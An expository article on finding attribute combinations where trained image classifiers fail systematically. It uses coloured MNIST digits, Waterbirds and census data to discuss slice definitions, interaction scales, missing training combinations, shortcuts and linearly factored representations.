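# Finding the attribute combinations on which trained classifiers fail

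## Classifiers, attributes and systematic errors

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might take a chest X-ray and return either "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs for which it returns the correct class, but a classifier with high accuracy can still do very badly on a recognisable group of inputs. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes such a case from radiology. Classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, so they were often wrong about patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

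Some of these groups are easy to name in advance, and a developer can check them one at a time. Others combine two or more properties that each look harmless or nearly harmless when checked alone. These groups are harder to find because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of properties.

### Training, validation and test data

A modern classifier is a program whose rules are learned from examples instead of written by hand. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A training procedure sets these using a training set, in which each example has a label giving its correct class. For each example, the program computes a probability for every class, and a loss function measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the label as a single number. Log loss, a common choice, depends on the probability that the classifier gave to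 the correct class. It is zero for a perfect classifier and 0.693 for one that always gives two classes an even chance (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*). The procedure changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and usually goes through the training set many times.

By the end of training, the classifier may get nearly every training example right, so its training accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs. Developers therefore hold back some labelled data as a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the classifier and decide when to stop training. Because they keep the version that does best on the validation set, its accuracy there tends to be slightly too high. They report its accuracy on the test set, which they don't use to make any of these choices. People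 who look for a classifier's weak spots also use held-back data. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that a deep network usually fits its training data so closely that its remaining mistakes there carry little information about new inputs.

Data are normally divided at random into training, validation and test sets. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that examples in all three are independent draws from one distribution, so each kind of input makes up about the same proportion of each set. If some kind of input is missing from the original pool, it is missing from both the training and test sets, so test accuracy does not measure how well the classifier handles it.

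### Ten digits in ten colours

MNIST is a widely used collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 images in its test set. In an artificial example, *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) coloured the digits blue, orange, green, red, purple, brown, pink, gray, yellow or cyan, and trained a small neural network to name both the digit and the colour.

An attribute is a describable property of an input, such as colour, and an attribute value is one setting of it, such as cyan. A combination has one value for each of two or more attributes, such as a cyan 7. Ten digits and ten colours give a grid of 100 combinations. Martin and colleagues' network must return both the digit and the colour, but an attribute need not be part of a classifier's output. A classifier that names only the digit can still fail on cyan images. The chest drain was also visible in the image without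 being part of the requested answer.

A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute value or a combination of values. The grid contains 20 slices defined by one value (such as all the 7s or all the cyan digits) and 100 defined by a pair, and each image belongs to three slices. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, an informal account of the Domino work, gives photographs of vintage cars as an everyday example and lists "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as synonyms.

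Suppose the 10,000 test images are split evenly, 100 to a cell, and a classifier gets every cyan 7 wrong and everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, which on its own gives a developer no reason for suspicion. A developer who checks each digit and each colour separately finds 90 per cent accuracy on the 7s and 90 per cent on the cyan digits. These look like two mild weaknesses, but both result from the classifier's complete failure on cyan 7s.

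### When an error counts as systematic

Eyuboglu and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let h be the classifier, X an input and Y its correct class, and let S equal 1 when the input belongs to the slice and 0 when it does not. Let ℓ score each answer, with higher scores for better answers; for accuracy, ℓ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

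E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

The left side is the average score on the slice, and the right side is the average score off it minus a margin ε. The margin depends on the application; Eyuboglu and colleagues use ten percentage points for accuracy. With that margin, a classifier that gets 60 per cent of cyan 7s right and 98 per cent of everything else satisfies the inequality. A classifier that gets 90 per cent of purple 3s right and 98 per cent of everything else does not, though it would with a margin of five points. A classifier that scores 55 per cent on every cell is bad overall but has no systematic failure in this sense. A fixed margin can also miss failures in very accurate classifiers. If the error rate is 1 per cent on the slice and 0.1 per cent off it, errors are ten times as frequent on the slice, but the difference is only 0.9 of a point.

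Yu and colleagues compare the slice with all the data, slice included, rather than with the remainder as in the formula above. So do Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. The choice hardly matters for one cell out of 100, but it does for a large slice. Chung and colleagues report on a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss is 0.41 on the 20,000 men, 0.22 on the 10,000 women and 0.35 on everyone. The men's loss is 0.19 above the women's but only 0.06 above the average, because men make up two-thirds of the data. Comparing the slice with the remainder avoids this dilution.

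The comparison group can also be narrower. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares inputs of one class that have an attribute with inputs of the same class that lack it. On the grid, this means comparing cyan 7s with 7s in other colours. If the classifier is weak on 7s in every colour, it will do worse on cyan 7s than on the rest of the grid, but about as well as on other 7s.

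This trouble arises because slices overlap. Chung and colleagues address it by discarding a slice if a shorter description, with one or more of its conditions removed, would also qualify. The rule works well when a classifier fails on every cyan digit and nothing else. Accuracy is 0 per cent on cyan 7s and 91 per cent elsewhere, and the same is true of every other cyan cell, but "cyan" alone also qualifies, so the tester reports the colour. The rule goes wrong when the classifier fails only on cyan 7s and the margin is five points. Accuracy is 90 per cent on 7s as a whole and 100 per cent on the other digits, and the figures are the same for cyan digits against the other colours. Both "7" and "cyan" therefore qualify, and the rule discards cyan 7s, the only cell at fault. The inequality alone is not enough to determine whether a failure belongs to a combination or to one of its values.

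These averages are expectations over every input that might arrive, and a test set holds only a sample of those inputs. A systematic failure therefore recurs on new data, so a classifier that fails on cyan 7s will err at about the same rate on a fresh batch of them. Scattered errors, such as those on a badly drawn 5 or a smudged digit, have no shared cause. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong in this way, each cell holds about two wrong answers in 100, and a cell that happens to hold five will probably look normal in the next sample.

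Label noise in a test set can make a correct classifier look wrong. If an image of a 4 is labelled 9, a classifier that returns 4 is counted as wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had crowd workers check 100 labels that an algorithm had flagged in the MNIST test set. The workers rejected 15, or 0.15 per cent of the whole set. So few bad labels have little effect if they are scattered, but Northcutt and colleagues found that mislabelling across ten common data sets was mostly systematic. If all 15 fell in a single cell of 100 images, they would look like an error rate of 15 per cent. A tester who finds a weak slice therefore has to check the labels before blaming the classifier. A classifier trained on bad labels does give wrong answers, and Eyuboglu and colleagues count such labels among the common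 causes of underperforming slices.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier err, typically by computing a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. An altered cyan 7 still looks like a cyan 7, and the classifier may handle every unaltered cyan 7 correctly. The error comes from the computed change, which a tester would be very unlikely to find by drawing ordinary images from the slice.

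Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use "blindspot" for any set of images that are united by one concept and on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. The term is more useful if limited to systematic failures that the usual test set does not reveal. The test set may contain no examples of the slice, or it may contain many without a record of the attribute needed to group them. Stanford AI Lab points out, for example, that many chest X-ray collections do not record which images show a chest tube.

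### Three images, and a slice that nobody can describe

Suppose a test set contains three brown 4s and the classifier gets two of them wrong. Its accuracy on them is one third, against 90 per cent elsewhere, and that gap is larger than any sensible margin. But a classifier that errs at random on 10 per cent of all inputs will get at least two out of three wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time, so a tester who checks 1,000 slices of this size should expect about 28 false alarms. The inequality concerns accuracy on brown 4s in general, and three examples are too few to estimate that well.

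A working definition therefore needs a rule about size, and published rules differ. Chung and colleagues look for large slices and require the difference in loss to be both statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual losses. *AutoSlicer* (2022) lets the user set the minimum slice size. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which concerns fairness between groups of people, multiplies a group's share of the population by its deviation from the overall rate and caps the product. If the same measure is applied to accuracy, a two-point gap on half of all inputs scores 0.01, which is slightly worse than the 0.009 for a 90-point gap on 1 per cent of inputs.

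There are two reasons for these rules. A slice may have too few images for a reliable measurement, which a tester can sometimes fix by collecting more or, in the colour example, by tinting more 4s brown. A slice may also be too rare to matter, which depends on how the classifier will be used. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a car classifier that seems to struggle with photographs of car interiors and of racing cars, both rare kinds of car picture. A maker of self-driving cars may not care about the interiors. A broadcaster with the rights to Formula 1 would care a great deal about the racing cars, but a rule requiring a minimum share of the data would leave them out of the results.

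The opposite difficulty is a slice with plenty of members and no description. If any set of inputs could count as a slice, so could the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Accuracy would be zero on that slice and 100 per cent on all other inputs, so every imperfect classifier would have a systematic failure. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection in their own setting, where anybody could accuse an imperfect classifier of unfairness to exactly those people whom it misclassified. Plumb and colleagues give a more convincing version. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of images of zebras with people. The 10 per cent that it gets wrong all show zebras with people, so they appear to form a slice with a description and an accuracy of zero. But the description also fits the images that the classifier gets right, and there are nine times as many of those.

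The collection lacks coherence, a shared concept that determines which new inputs belong. Eyuboglu and colleagues require a concept that a domain expert would recognise. Johnson and colleagues ask for a single concept that a person can understand, and they test the description rather than the collection. Under their test, a claim that the classifier underperforms on some group is correct only if accuracy over all the images that match the description falls short by more than a threshold. In tabular data, coherence is usually easy to achieve. Chung and colleagues define a slice as a list of conditions joined by "and", and prefer short lists because "country = Germany" is easier to understand than the same condition plus an age range and a postcode. *AutoSlicer* lets the user cap the number of features in the list, partly for the same reason.

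Yu and colleagues assess coherence without a human judge. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in a numerical representation of the data and measure how densely the members of a slice are linked to one another, so a tight cluster can count as coherent even if no words describe it. A classifier might, for example, fail reliably on images that share a texture people have no name for, and this failure would recur on new samples as surely as one on cyan 7s. Defining slices by describable attributes excludes such failures. This is reasonable for combinations of attributes, because the remedies depend on a description. Johnson and colleagues observe that a company can send its test cars out to photograph more stop signs in snow, or delay a launch in snowy regions, only after somebody has worked out that snow is the problem.

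### Searching with a limited number of tests

A tester can check every cell of the coloured-digit grid, which takes 2,000 runs of the classifier at 20 images a cell. A third attribute with ten values raises the number of cells to 1,000, and six attributes with ten values each make a million. Martin and colleagues also examined a system that detects other aircraft in flight. Five attributes, among them cloud cover, season and weather, gave 1,440 combinations, and each needed its own synthetic scene to test. The query budget is the number of inputs that a tester can create or collect, run through the classifier and mark. With more than a few attributes, it is usually far too small for a full check.

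Anyone who has to vouch for a classifier with a limited number of tests must work out which combinations fail, why they fail, and how to find them. The answers depend on one another. If the cause is something like a colour that was absent from the training images, two or three failures on cyan digits strongly suggest that the remaining cyan cells will fail too, and a tester can run the next tests there. If the failing cells have nothing in common, a failure in one doesn't help predict the others, and finding them all requires testing every cell.

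## What makes a failure compositional

A compositional failure is a systematic failure on a combination whose individual values the classifier handles in other combinations. Suppose a classifier is tested on digits in ten colours and gets cyan 7s wrong. If it cannot recognise a 7 in any colour, the failure is not compositional, and a tester who reports only cyan 7s has found a tenth of the problem. To call cyan 7s a compositional failure, the tester must find low accuracy on cyan 7s, good accuracy on 7s in the other nine colours, and good accuracy on the other nine digits in cyan.

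According to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of combinatorial generalisation, and some use the term interchangeably with compositional generalisation. The paper distinguishes new combinations of features (a blue square, after training on blue circles and red squares) from new combinations of objects. The digit grid falls into the first category, since each image contains one object. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies a different problem, the accuracy a model loses when it has to judge several parts of a scene jointly instead of one at a time. That loss depends on how the tester asks, and it could appear on a combination the model saw thousands of times in training.

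Formal definitions mostly describe the data, not the classifier's errors. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines a compositional shift by two conditions. Images of any given attribute combination come from the same distribution in training and in use, and some combinations met in use are absent from training, although each of their attribute values occurs there. The paper's running example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs labeled waterbird or landbird, with water or land in the background. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, the classifier has still seen waterbirds (on water) and land (behind landbirds). *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter requirement that no combination occur in both the training and the test data.

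A classifier can keep its accuracy under either kind of shift, and it can fail on combinations that were in its training data. A tester without access to that data can therefore establish that the classifier fails on a combination, but not whether the combination was missing from training.

### A failure that averages hide

Suppose a test set contains two digits in two colours, with equal numbers of images in each of the four cells, and a classifier has the following accuracies.

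| | Blue | Cyan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Testing one attribute at a time gives 80 per cent accuracy for each digit and each colour. Yet the classifier misreads two in five cyan 3s and two in five blue 7s. Both combinations meet the definition, because the classifier reads blue 3s and cyan 7s perfectly, which covers both digits and both colours. In the previous section, the failure on cyan 7s lowered accuracy to 90 per cent for both cyan and 7s. Here the perfect combinations exactly offset the failing ones, so the single-attribute scores don't reveal the failures.

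Kearns and colleagues open their theory of auditing subgroups with a fairness version of this table. Race and gender each take two values, spread evenly and independently over a population, and a classifier returns "positive" only for black men and white women. Men and women each receive a positive answer half the time, as do black and white people, but black women never receive one. Kearns and colleagues invented this example, but they also found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

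Averages can hide the failure even more when the cells are unequal in size. Suppose there are as many 3s as 7s, but 95 per cent of the 3s are blue and 95 per cent of the 7s are cyan. With the same four accuracies, the average for each digit and each colour is now 98 per cent, because the weak cells, cyan 3s and blue 7s, together hold only one image in 20.

### Worse than the parts predict

In that table, the classifier handled each value perfectly in at least one combination. Results are rarely so clean, so "handles" needs a closer definition. Suppose accuracy is 98 per cent on blue 3s, 90 per cent on blue 7s and 88 per cent on cyan 3s. Changing the digit lowers accuracy by eight points, and changing the colour lowers it by ten. Cyan 7s involve both changes, so a tester should expect accuracy below 88 per cent, and has to decide how far below before blaming the combination.

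Auditors often do not compare a combination's result with what the separate effects of its attributes predict. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how language models treat people with different identities, describes a common rule that reports a combination whenever it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. The rule would report cyan 7s at 80 per cent accuracy, even though the separate losses for cyan and for 7s fully account for that figure. It can also miss a real interaction when the two effects point in opposite directions. *LLM GerryMandering* instead tests whether the observed result differs from a prediction that includes the effect of every attribute but no interaction between them.

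The prediction depends on how the losses combine. If they add in percentage points, accuracy in the fourth cell should be 98 − 8 − 10 = 80 per cent. If they add in log-odds, the factors by which they reduce the odds of a correct answer multiply. These odds are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so they are 49 for blue 3s (98 to 2), 9 for blue 7s and about 7.3 for cyan 3s. Changing the digit divides the odds by 5.4, and changing the colour divides them by 6.7. Dividing 49 by both factors leaves odds of 1.35, an accuracy of about 57 per cent.

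*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the corresponding formulas for two treatments. It also gives a formula for plain ratios, which a tester can apply to accuracies or error rates.

| How the losses combine | Predicted accuracy on cyan 7s | An observed 70% lies |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points add | 80% | 10 points below the prediction |
| Ratios of accuracy multiply | 81% | 11 points below the prediction |
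| Log-odds add | 57% | 13 points above the prediction |
| Ratios of error rate multiply | 40% | 30 points above the prediction |

So with the same four numbers, an observed 70 per cent is a compositional failure on the percentage-point scale but better than expected on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale is unavoidable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one varies with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, so a tester who picks the scale after seeing the results can nearly always find an interaction.

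The dispute disappears when at least one of the two values does not change accuracy by itself. With 98 per cent on blue 3s, 90 on blue 7s and 98 on cyan 3s, every row of the table gives 90 per cent for cyan 7s. The dispute also disappears when the effects cross, as in the two-by-two example, where cyan lowers accuracy on the 3s and raises it on the 7s, because no rescaling that keeps accuracies in order can turn a loss into a gain.

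In intermediate cases, percentage points are the better default for someone who wants to know how many extra mistakes a combination causes, which here is ten in every 100 images. They give impossible answers when the separate losses are large. For example, cells at 98, 45 and 40 per cent lead to a prediction of −13 per cent for the fourth. Log-odds always stay within range, but they can make a very low accuracy count as expected, and a car maker will not care that 57 per cent was expected. A cell at 70 per cent is a systematic failure under any sensible margin, and the scale only determines whether the failure is attributed to the combination or to its two values separately.

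### Missing values, missing pairs and larger gaps

Martin and colleagues trained their digit-and-colour network on three reduced versions of the grid to give a language-model agent something to find. One version had no 7s, one had no cyan digits, and one lacked ten randomly chosen digit–colour pairs. Each version lacks ten of the 100 cells, but removing a whole digit or colour affects training quite differently from removing random pairs.

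If the training set contains no 7s, training never rewards the answer 7, so the network will misread 7s in every colour. Likewise, if it contains no cyan, the network will misname the colour of every cyan digit, though a network that named only the digit could still go by its shape. These are failures on a missing value. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six image collections. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalised properly to attribute values absent from training.

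Removing ten scattered digit-colour pairs almost certainly leaves every digit and every colour in the training data. A whole digit or colour would disappear only if all ten pairs fell in one row or one column of the grid, which has about one chance in 870 billion. On average, each digit keeps nine of its ten colours. Of the three versions, only this one removes combinations while keeping the individual values, so only this one can produce compositional failures by omission. Martin and colleagues treat the removed pairs as the failures to be found, but a network that has seen 7s in nine other colours and the nine other digits in cyan may well read a cyan 7 correctly.

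With three attributes, a missing combination may contain a pair of values that never appears in training, or all of its pairs may appear there. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses ten digits, four digit colours and four background colours, which makes 160 cells, and keeps 40 of them out of training. Leaving out a pair of digit colour and background, such as cyan on navy, removes ten cells, one for each digit, so four such pairs account for 40. Leaving out only the cyan 7 on navy removes one cell, and all three of its pairs stay in training: cyan 7s on other backgrounds, 7s on navy in other colours, and other cyan digits on navy. A classifier that has learned something about pairs can use all three in the second case but not in the first. Camposampiero and colleagues grade such cases with an index of how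 many values a test input shares with its closest training example.

Any claim that a combination is missing from the training data has to state how many attributes it involves. Six attributes with ten values each give 1,500 pairs and a million complete combinations. A training set of 10,000 images could contain every pair many times over, yet it holds at most 1 per cent of the complete combinations, so practically every new image would have a complete combination not seen in training. The most informative claim is about the smallest missing combination, and the same applies to failures. If the classifier misreads all cyan digits on navy, the failing combination is the colour pair, and listing it as ten triples, one for each digit, obscures this.

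### Rare and hard combinations

Many combinations are rare in the training data but not absent. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds training set has 56 of the 4,795 photographs, according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smallest group has 1,387 of 162,770. A classifier may or may not fail on a combination because it is rare. If it does fail on a rare combination but handles both values in other combinations, the failure is compositional by the definition above, and rarity is the likely cause.

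Rare groups and missing groups need different remedies. A developer can multiply the loss on each example from a rare group so that the group has more influence on training. With a weight of 20, for example, 56 photographs count as 1,120. Weighting has no effect on a group with no training examples, and *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) explicitly excludes such groups from its scope.

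Other combinations are hard for any classifier. An image of a dark brown 4 on a dark brown background hardly contains a digit any more. The classifier reads 4s on other backgrounds and other digits on brown, so all three measurements point to a compositional failure, but a perfect classifier would do no better. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, by Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, accounts for this in its definition of a systematic error. It subtracts the best possible classifier's loss on the subgroup from the tested classifier's average loss there, and counts the subgroup as a systematic error only if the difference is large. If the tested classifier misreads 45 per cent of the brown-on-brown digits and the best possible classifier would misread 40 per cent, only five points are due to the tested classifier.

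The best possible loss usually cannot be measured, so Metzen and colleagues consider only subgroups in which the right class is obvious and assume that this loss is close to zero. A second classifier provides a rough check. One of their examples uses computer-generated pictures of a small orange minivan seen from the rear in a snowy forest. An older network, VGG16, classified 65 per cent of them as "minivan" and 25 per cent as "snowplow". A newer one, ConvNeXt-B, classified 99 per cent as "minivan", so the pictures are not too hard. Failure by both classifiers would not show that the pictures were too hard, because the two might share a blind spot.

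### The cow on the beach

A shortcut is a feature that goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, like the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The standard example is a cow on a beach, which Metzen and colleagues cite as an image that classifiers get wrong when the background changes. Yang and colleagues explain the mechanism with Bayes' theorem, splitting the probability of a class into one factor for the features that define it, one for other attributes, and one for how common the class is. When an attribute accompanies a class much more often in training than it will later, the factor for other attributes is too large.

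Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95 per cent of the cows on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. A classifier that learns these proportions will treat sand as evidence for a camel at 19 to 1. Suppose it then sees a cow on a beach, and the animal's shape favours a cow at 10 to 1. If it multiplies these odds, it will favour a camel at almost 2 to 1. On grass, the same shape would give 190 to 1 for a cow. The classifier gets cows on grass and camels on sand right and both unusual pairings wrong, which is the two-by-two pattern.

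A shortcut is therefore a reason why a classifier fails, and compositional failure is a pattern in its errors. The cow on a beach usually involves more than one of the causes at once:

- If 5 per cent of the training cows stand on sand, the combination is rare and the background is a shortcut. More weight on those cows weakens the shortcut.
- If no cow stands on sand, the combination is missing, and the background rules out "cow" however clear the shape. One gap in the data accounts for both problems. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) takes the general view that shortcut learning is one consequence of such gaps.
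- If the training set has no beaches at all, the beach is an unseen value. The tester has to try other animals there before calling the failure compositional, because the classifier may be lost on every beach.

Missing combinations do not always create a strong shortcut. In a full grid of colours and digits that lacks only cyan 7s, cyan rules out one digit and favours none of the other nine, so a failure on cyan 7s would have little to do with inferring the digit from the colour. The wrong answers help to show whether a classifier is using a shortcut. One that relies on the background will call a cow on a beach a camel, and will probably call a sheep there a camel too.

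Half of the 12 data sets that Yang and colleagues examined show more than one type of imbalance. Jeon, Choi and colleagues deliberately created such combinations in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). In images of simple coloured shapes, they could tie shape to colour (only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts), make one colour scarce, leave one out, or combine several of these changes across different attributes. Over more than 100,000 trained models, two or three problems together were typically worse than one. But when a severe problem joined milder ones, the milder ones tended to add little harm. A developer who fixes a milder problem first may therefore see almost no improvement and wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

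### Do these failures need a measure of their own?

The case for one has four premises.

1. Classifiers in use meet combinations that their training data lacked.
2. A classifier that handles each value can still fail on the combination.
3. Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not register such failures.
4. The usual cures for weak groups need training examples of the group.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports the first premise with evidence from LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images in which many plausible attribute-object pairs are rare or absent. For the second, the two-by-two table shows that such failures are possible, but only experiments can show how common they are. The third holds because random splitting gives the test set the same gaps as the training set. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) found an extreme case in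 a collection of aerial images that people search by voice. The standard test split contains practically no new pairs of attribute and object category, so a model could score well by memorising the pairs in the training set. The fourth premise is the point about weights and empty groups.

One objection is that compositional failures are rare-subgroup errors under a new name, since a missing combination is a rare one whose frequency is zero. Researchers already measure performance on rare groups with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, and have training methods that raise it. One of these, group distributionally robust optimisation, puts the most weight on the group with the highest loss.

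Mahajan and colleagues removed one group from the training and validation data but left the test data unchanged. They repeated this for each group and averaged the results. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and for the group-robust method.

| Data set | Ordinary, all groups | Ordinary, one missing | Group-robust, all groups | Group-robust, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
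| CelebA (faces) | 52.0% | 39.0% | 91.0% | 67.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 63.0% | 60.5% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.0% | 7.5% | 57.0% | 34.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.0% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |

On CelebA, the robust method almost solves the rare-group problem but loses 23 points when a group is missing from the data. If a missing group were just a very rare one, a method that copes with a group making up 0.9 per cent of the data should not lose that much. On CivilComments the method loses only three points, so there it is nearly right to treat a missing group as a very rare one.

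The figures have a weakness as evidence about combinations, though, because removing one group also strengthens a shortcut when there are only two classes and two backgrounds. Once the waterbirds on land are gone, a land background always means a landbird. Some of the 23 points may come from this shortcut, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the missing combination.

The objection is also correct that the formula need not change. Worst-group accuracy works for a missing combination if the test set contains it. The data must change, because someone has to collect or create images of a combination that the training set lacks. If Mahajan and colleagues had also dropped each group from the test data, as an ordinary random split would have done, they would not have recorded any loss on it.

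## What classifiers do with combinations missing from training

A classifier trained without any cyan 7s may well classify one correctly. Whether it does depends largely on how its neural network represents digits and colours. The network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that reaches the final layer is the network's representation of the image. The final layer gives each class a score, a weighted sum of these numbers, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

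### Three corners fix the fourth

Suppose a representation places each image at a point on a plane, using two numbers where real networks use hundreds or thousands. Blue 3s lie at (1, 1), blue 7s at (5, 2) and cyan 3s at (2, 4), and the training set has no cyan 7s. Changing a blue 3 into a blue 7 adds (4, 1). If the representation is the sum of one part for the digit and one part for the colour, changing a cyan 3 into a cyan 7 also adds (4, 1), so cyan 7s must lie at (2, 4) + (4, 1) = (6, 5). This is the blue 7 point plus the cyan 3 point minus the blue 3 point, and the four points form a parallelogram.

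```
        cyan 3 (2, 4) ------------ cyan 7 (6, 5)
           /                          /
          /                          /
    blue 3 (1, 1) ------------ blue 7 (5, 2)
```

Researchers call such a representation linearly factored. The final layer can use it to classify a cyan 7 without having been trained on one. Ordinary training with log loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups of training points. Here that boundary is where the score 3x − y equals 7.5, with x and y being the two numbers. This is halfway between 2, the score for both kinds of 3, and 13, the score for blue 7s. A cyan 7 scores 18 − 5 = 13, so the network classifies it as a 7. The same works for colour with the score 4y − x, which is 3 for both blue digits and 14 for both cyan ones.

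If the parts are entangled, this reasoning fails. The representation of a cyan 7 is then the sum of the two parts plus a term specific to that pair, and the three known corners do not constrain this extra term. If it is (−4, −1), cyan 7s land at (2, 4), the same point as the cyan 3s, and the network classifies them all as 3s. The training loss does not depend on the extra term, because no training image involves it.

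A perfect parallelogram does not guarantee that a classifier gets the missing combination right either. Suppose that turning a digit cyan adds (−3, 1) instead of (1, 3), so that cyan 3s lie at (−2, 2) and cyan 7s at (2, 3). If cyan 7s are missing from training, the widest-margin score for the digit is 4x + y, with the boundary at 13.5. Blue 3s score 5, cyan 3s −6 and blue 7s 22, all on the correct side, but cyan 7s score 11 and are classified as 3s. A score of x + 3y would separate all four cells, but widest-margin training on the other three does not find it. The classifier fails because the step to cyan undoes much of the step from 3 to 7, which cannot happen if the two steps are at right angles.

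Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved the general version for attributes with two values each. A final layer can classify the missing combinations correctly if the embedding is a sum of one part per attribute and the steps between values of different attributes are at right angles. This structure is also necessary if the final layer must classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted set of combinations, and retraining on a different permitted set must leave all its probabilities unchanged. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh acknowledge that requiring unchanged probabilities is an idealisation. A network can classify one particular missing combination correctly without meeting that requirement.

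### More combinations or more images

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined which training sets produce such representations. They took two attributes with n values each and let every value appear in k training combinations. With digit and colour as the attributes, the first digit appears in colours 1 to k, the second in colours 2 to k + 1, and so on, wrapping round. The remaining combinations are held out, though each of their values appears in training. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, from scratch on each training set, with one output for each attribute.

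When two attributes had three values each, and training paired each value with two values of the other attribute, the network was nearly perfect on the six combinations it had seen and much worse on the other three. On coloured digits, its accuracy in naming the digit fell by around 78 per cent. In every image collection, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell little, from 3 per cent for orientation in one collection to 17 per cent for object colour in another. A network that labels a cyan 7 as a cyan 3 still has the colour right, but testers who score only complete answers cannot distinguish this from getting both attributes wrong.

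They then tried larger training sets with the same combinations. For two collections they went from 7,500 images to 30,000, and the drop on unseen combinations stayed between 60 and 80 per cent. The design helps explain this, because each value had only one partner. If every 3 is blue and every 7 is cyan, colour alone predicts both labels, and the network cannot learn from more images of blue 3s and cyan 7s which attribute is which. MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects, provided a better test because each value had two of its three possible partners. Extra images did not help there either.

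Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on unseen ones. On the ten-by-ten grid of coloured digits, with 60,000 training images each time, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0 per cent when each value was paired with four values of the other attribute and 95.1 per cent when it was paired with eight, even though the number of images per combination fell from 1,500 to 750. A vision transformer reached 71.0 and 94.5 per cent. These figures average the two attributes, and they are optimistic because the experimenters used the test combinations to choose the best checkpoint from each training run. They also don't carry over to every grid. On a collection of invented shapes with 14 values per attribute, ResNet-50 reached only 80.1 per cent, although each value appeared in training with 13 of its 14 possible partners.

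Image generators show a similar pattern, although they draw a combination instead of naming it. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on coloured shapes, with about 15,000 images in every setting. Accuracy on held-out pairs of shape and colour was near 40 per cent when each shape appeared in two training colours on average, between 59 and 100 per cent with four, and 100 per cent with six or more. Combinations of shape and number of objects did not follow this pattern. With three-quarters of them in training, the generator drew the right shape in only 10 per cent of held-out cases and the right number in 46 per cent, partly because it drew objects that touched and the measuring program merged them into one. Camposampiero and colleagues found in their study of graded splits that some pairs of attributes are also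 much harder than others for classifiers.

### Two partners per value can be enough

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if the representation is perfectly additive, two training combinations per value are enough to learn a final layer that classifies all the others. Suppose training covers blue 3s, cyan 3s, cyan 5s, red 5s, red 7s and blue 7s. Red 3s are missing, but their representation equals cyan 3 − cyan 5 + red 5, which is another parallelogram. In larger grids, some missing combinations require a longer chain of such steps.

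The proof writes each observed cell as the sum of a digit part and a colour part, which gives 2n equations for 2n unknown parts. Adding a fixed vector to every digit part and subtracting it from every colour part changes none of the sums, so the equations are not independent, although the proof treats them as if they were. The result still holds because the parts of each attribute must also average to zero, which rules out such a shift.

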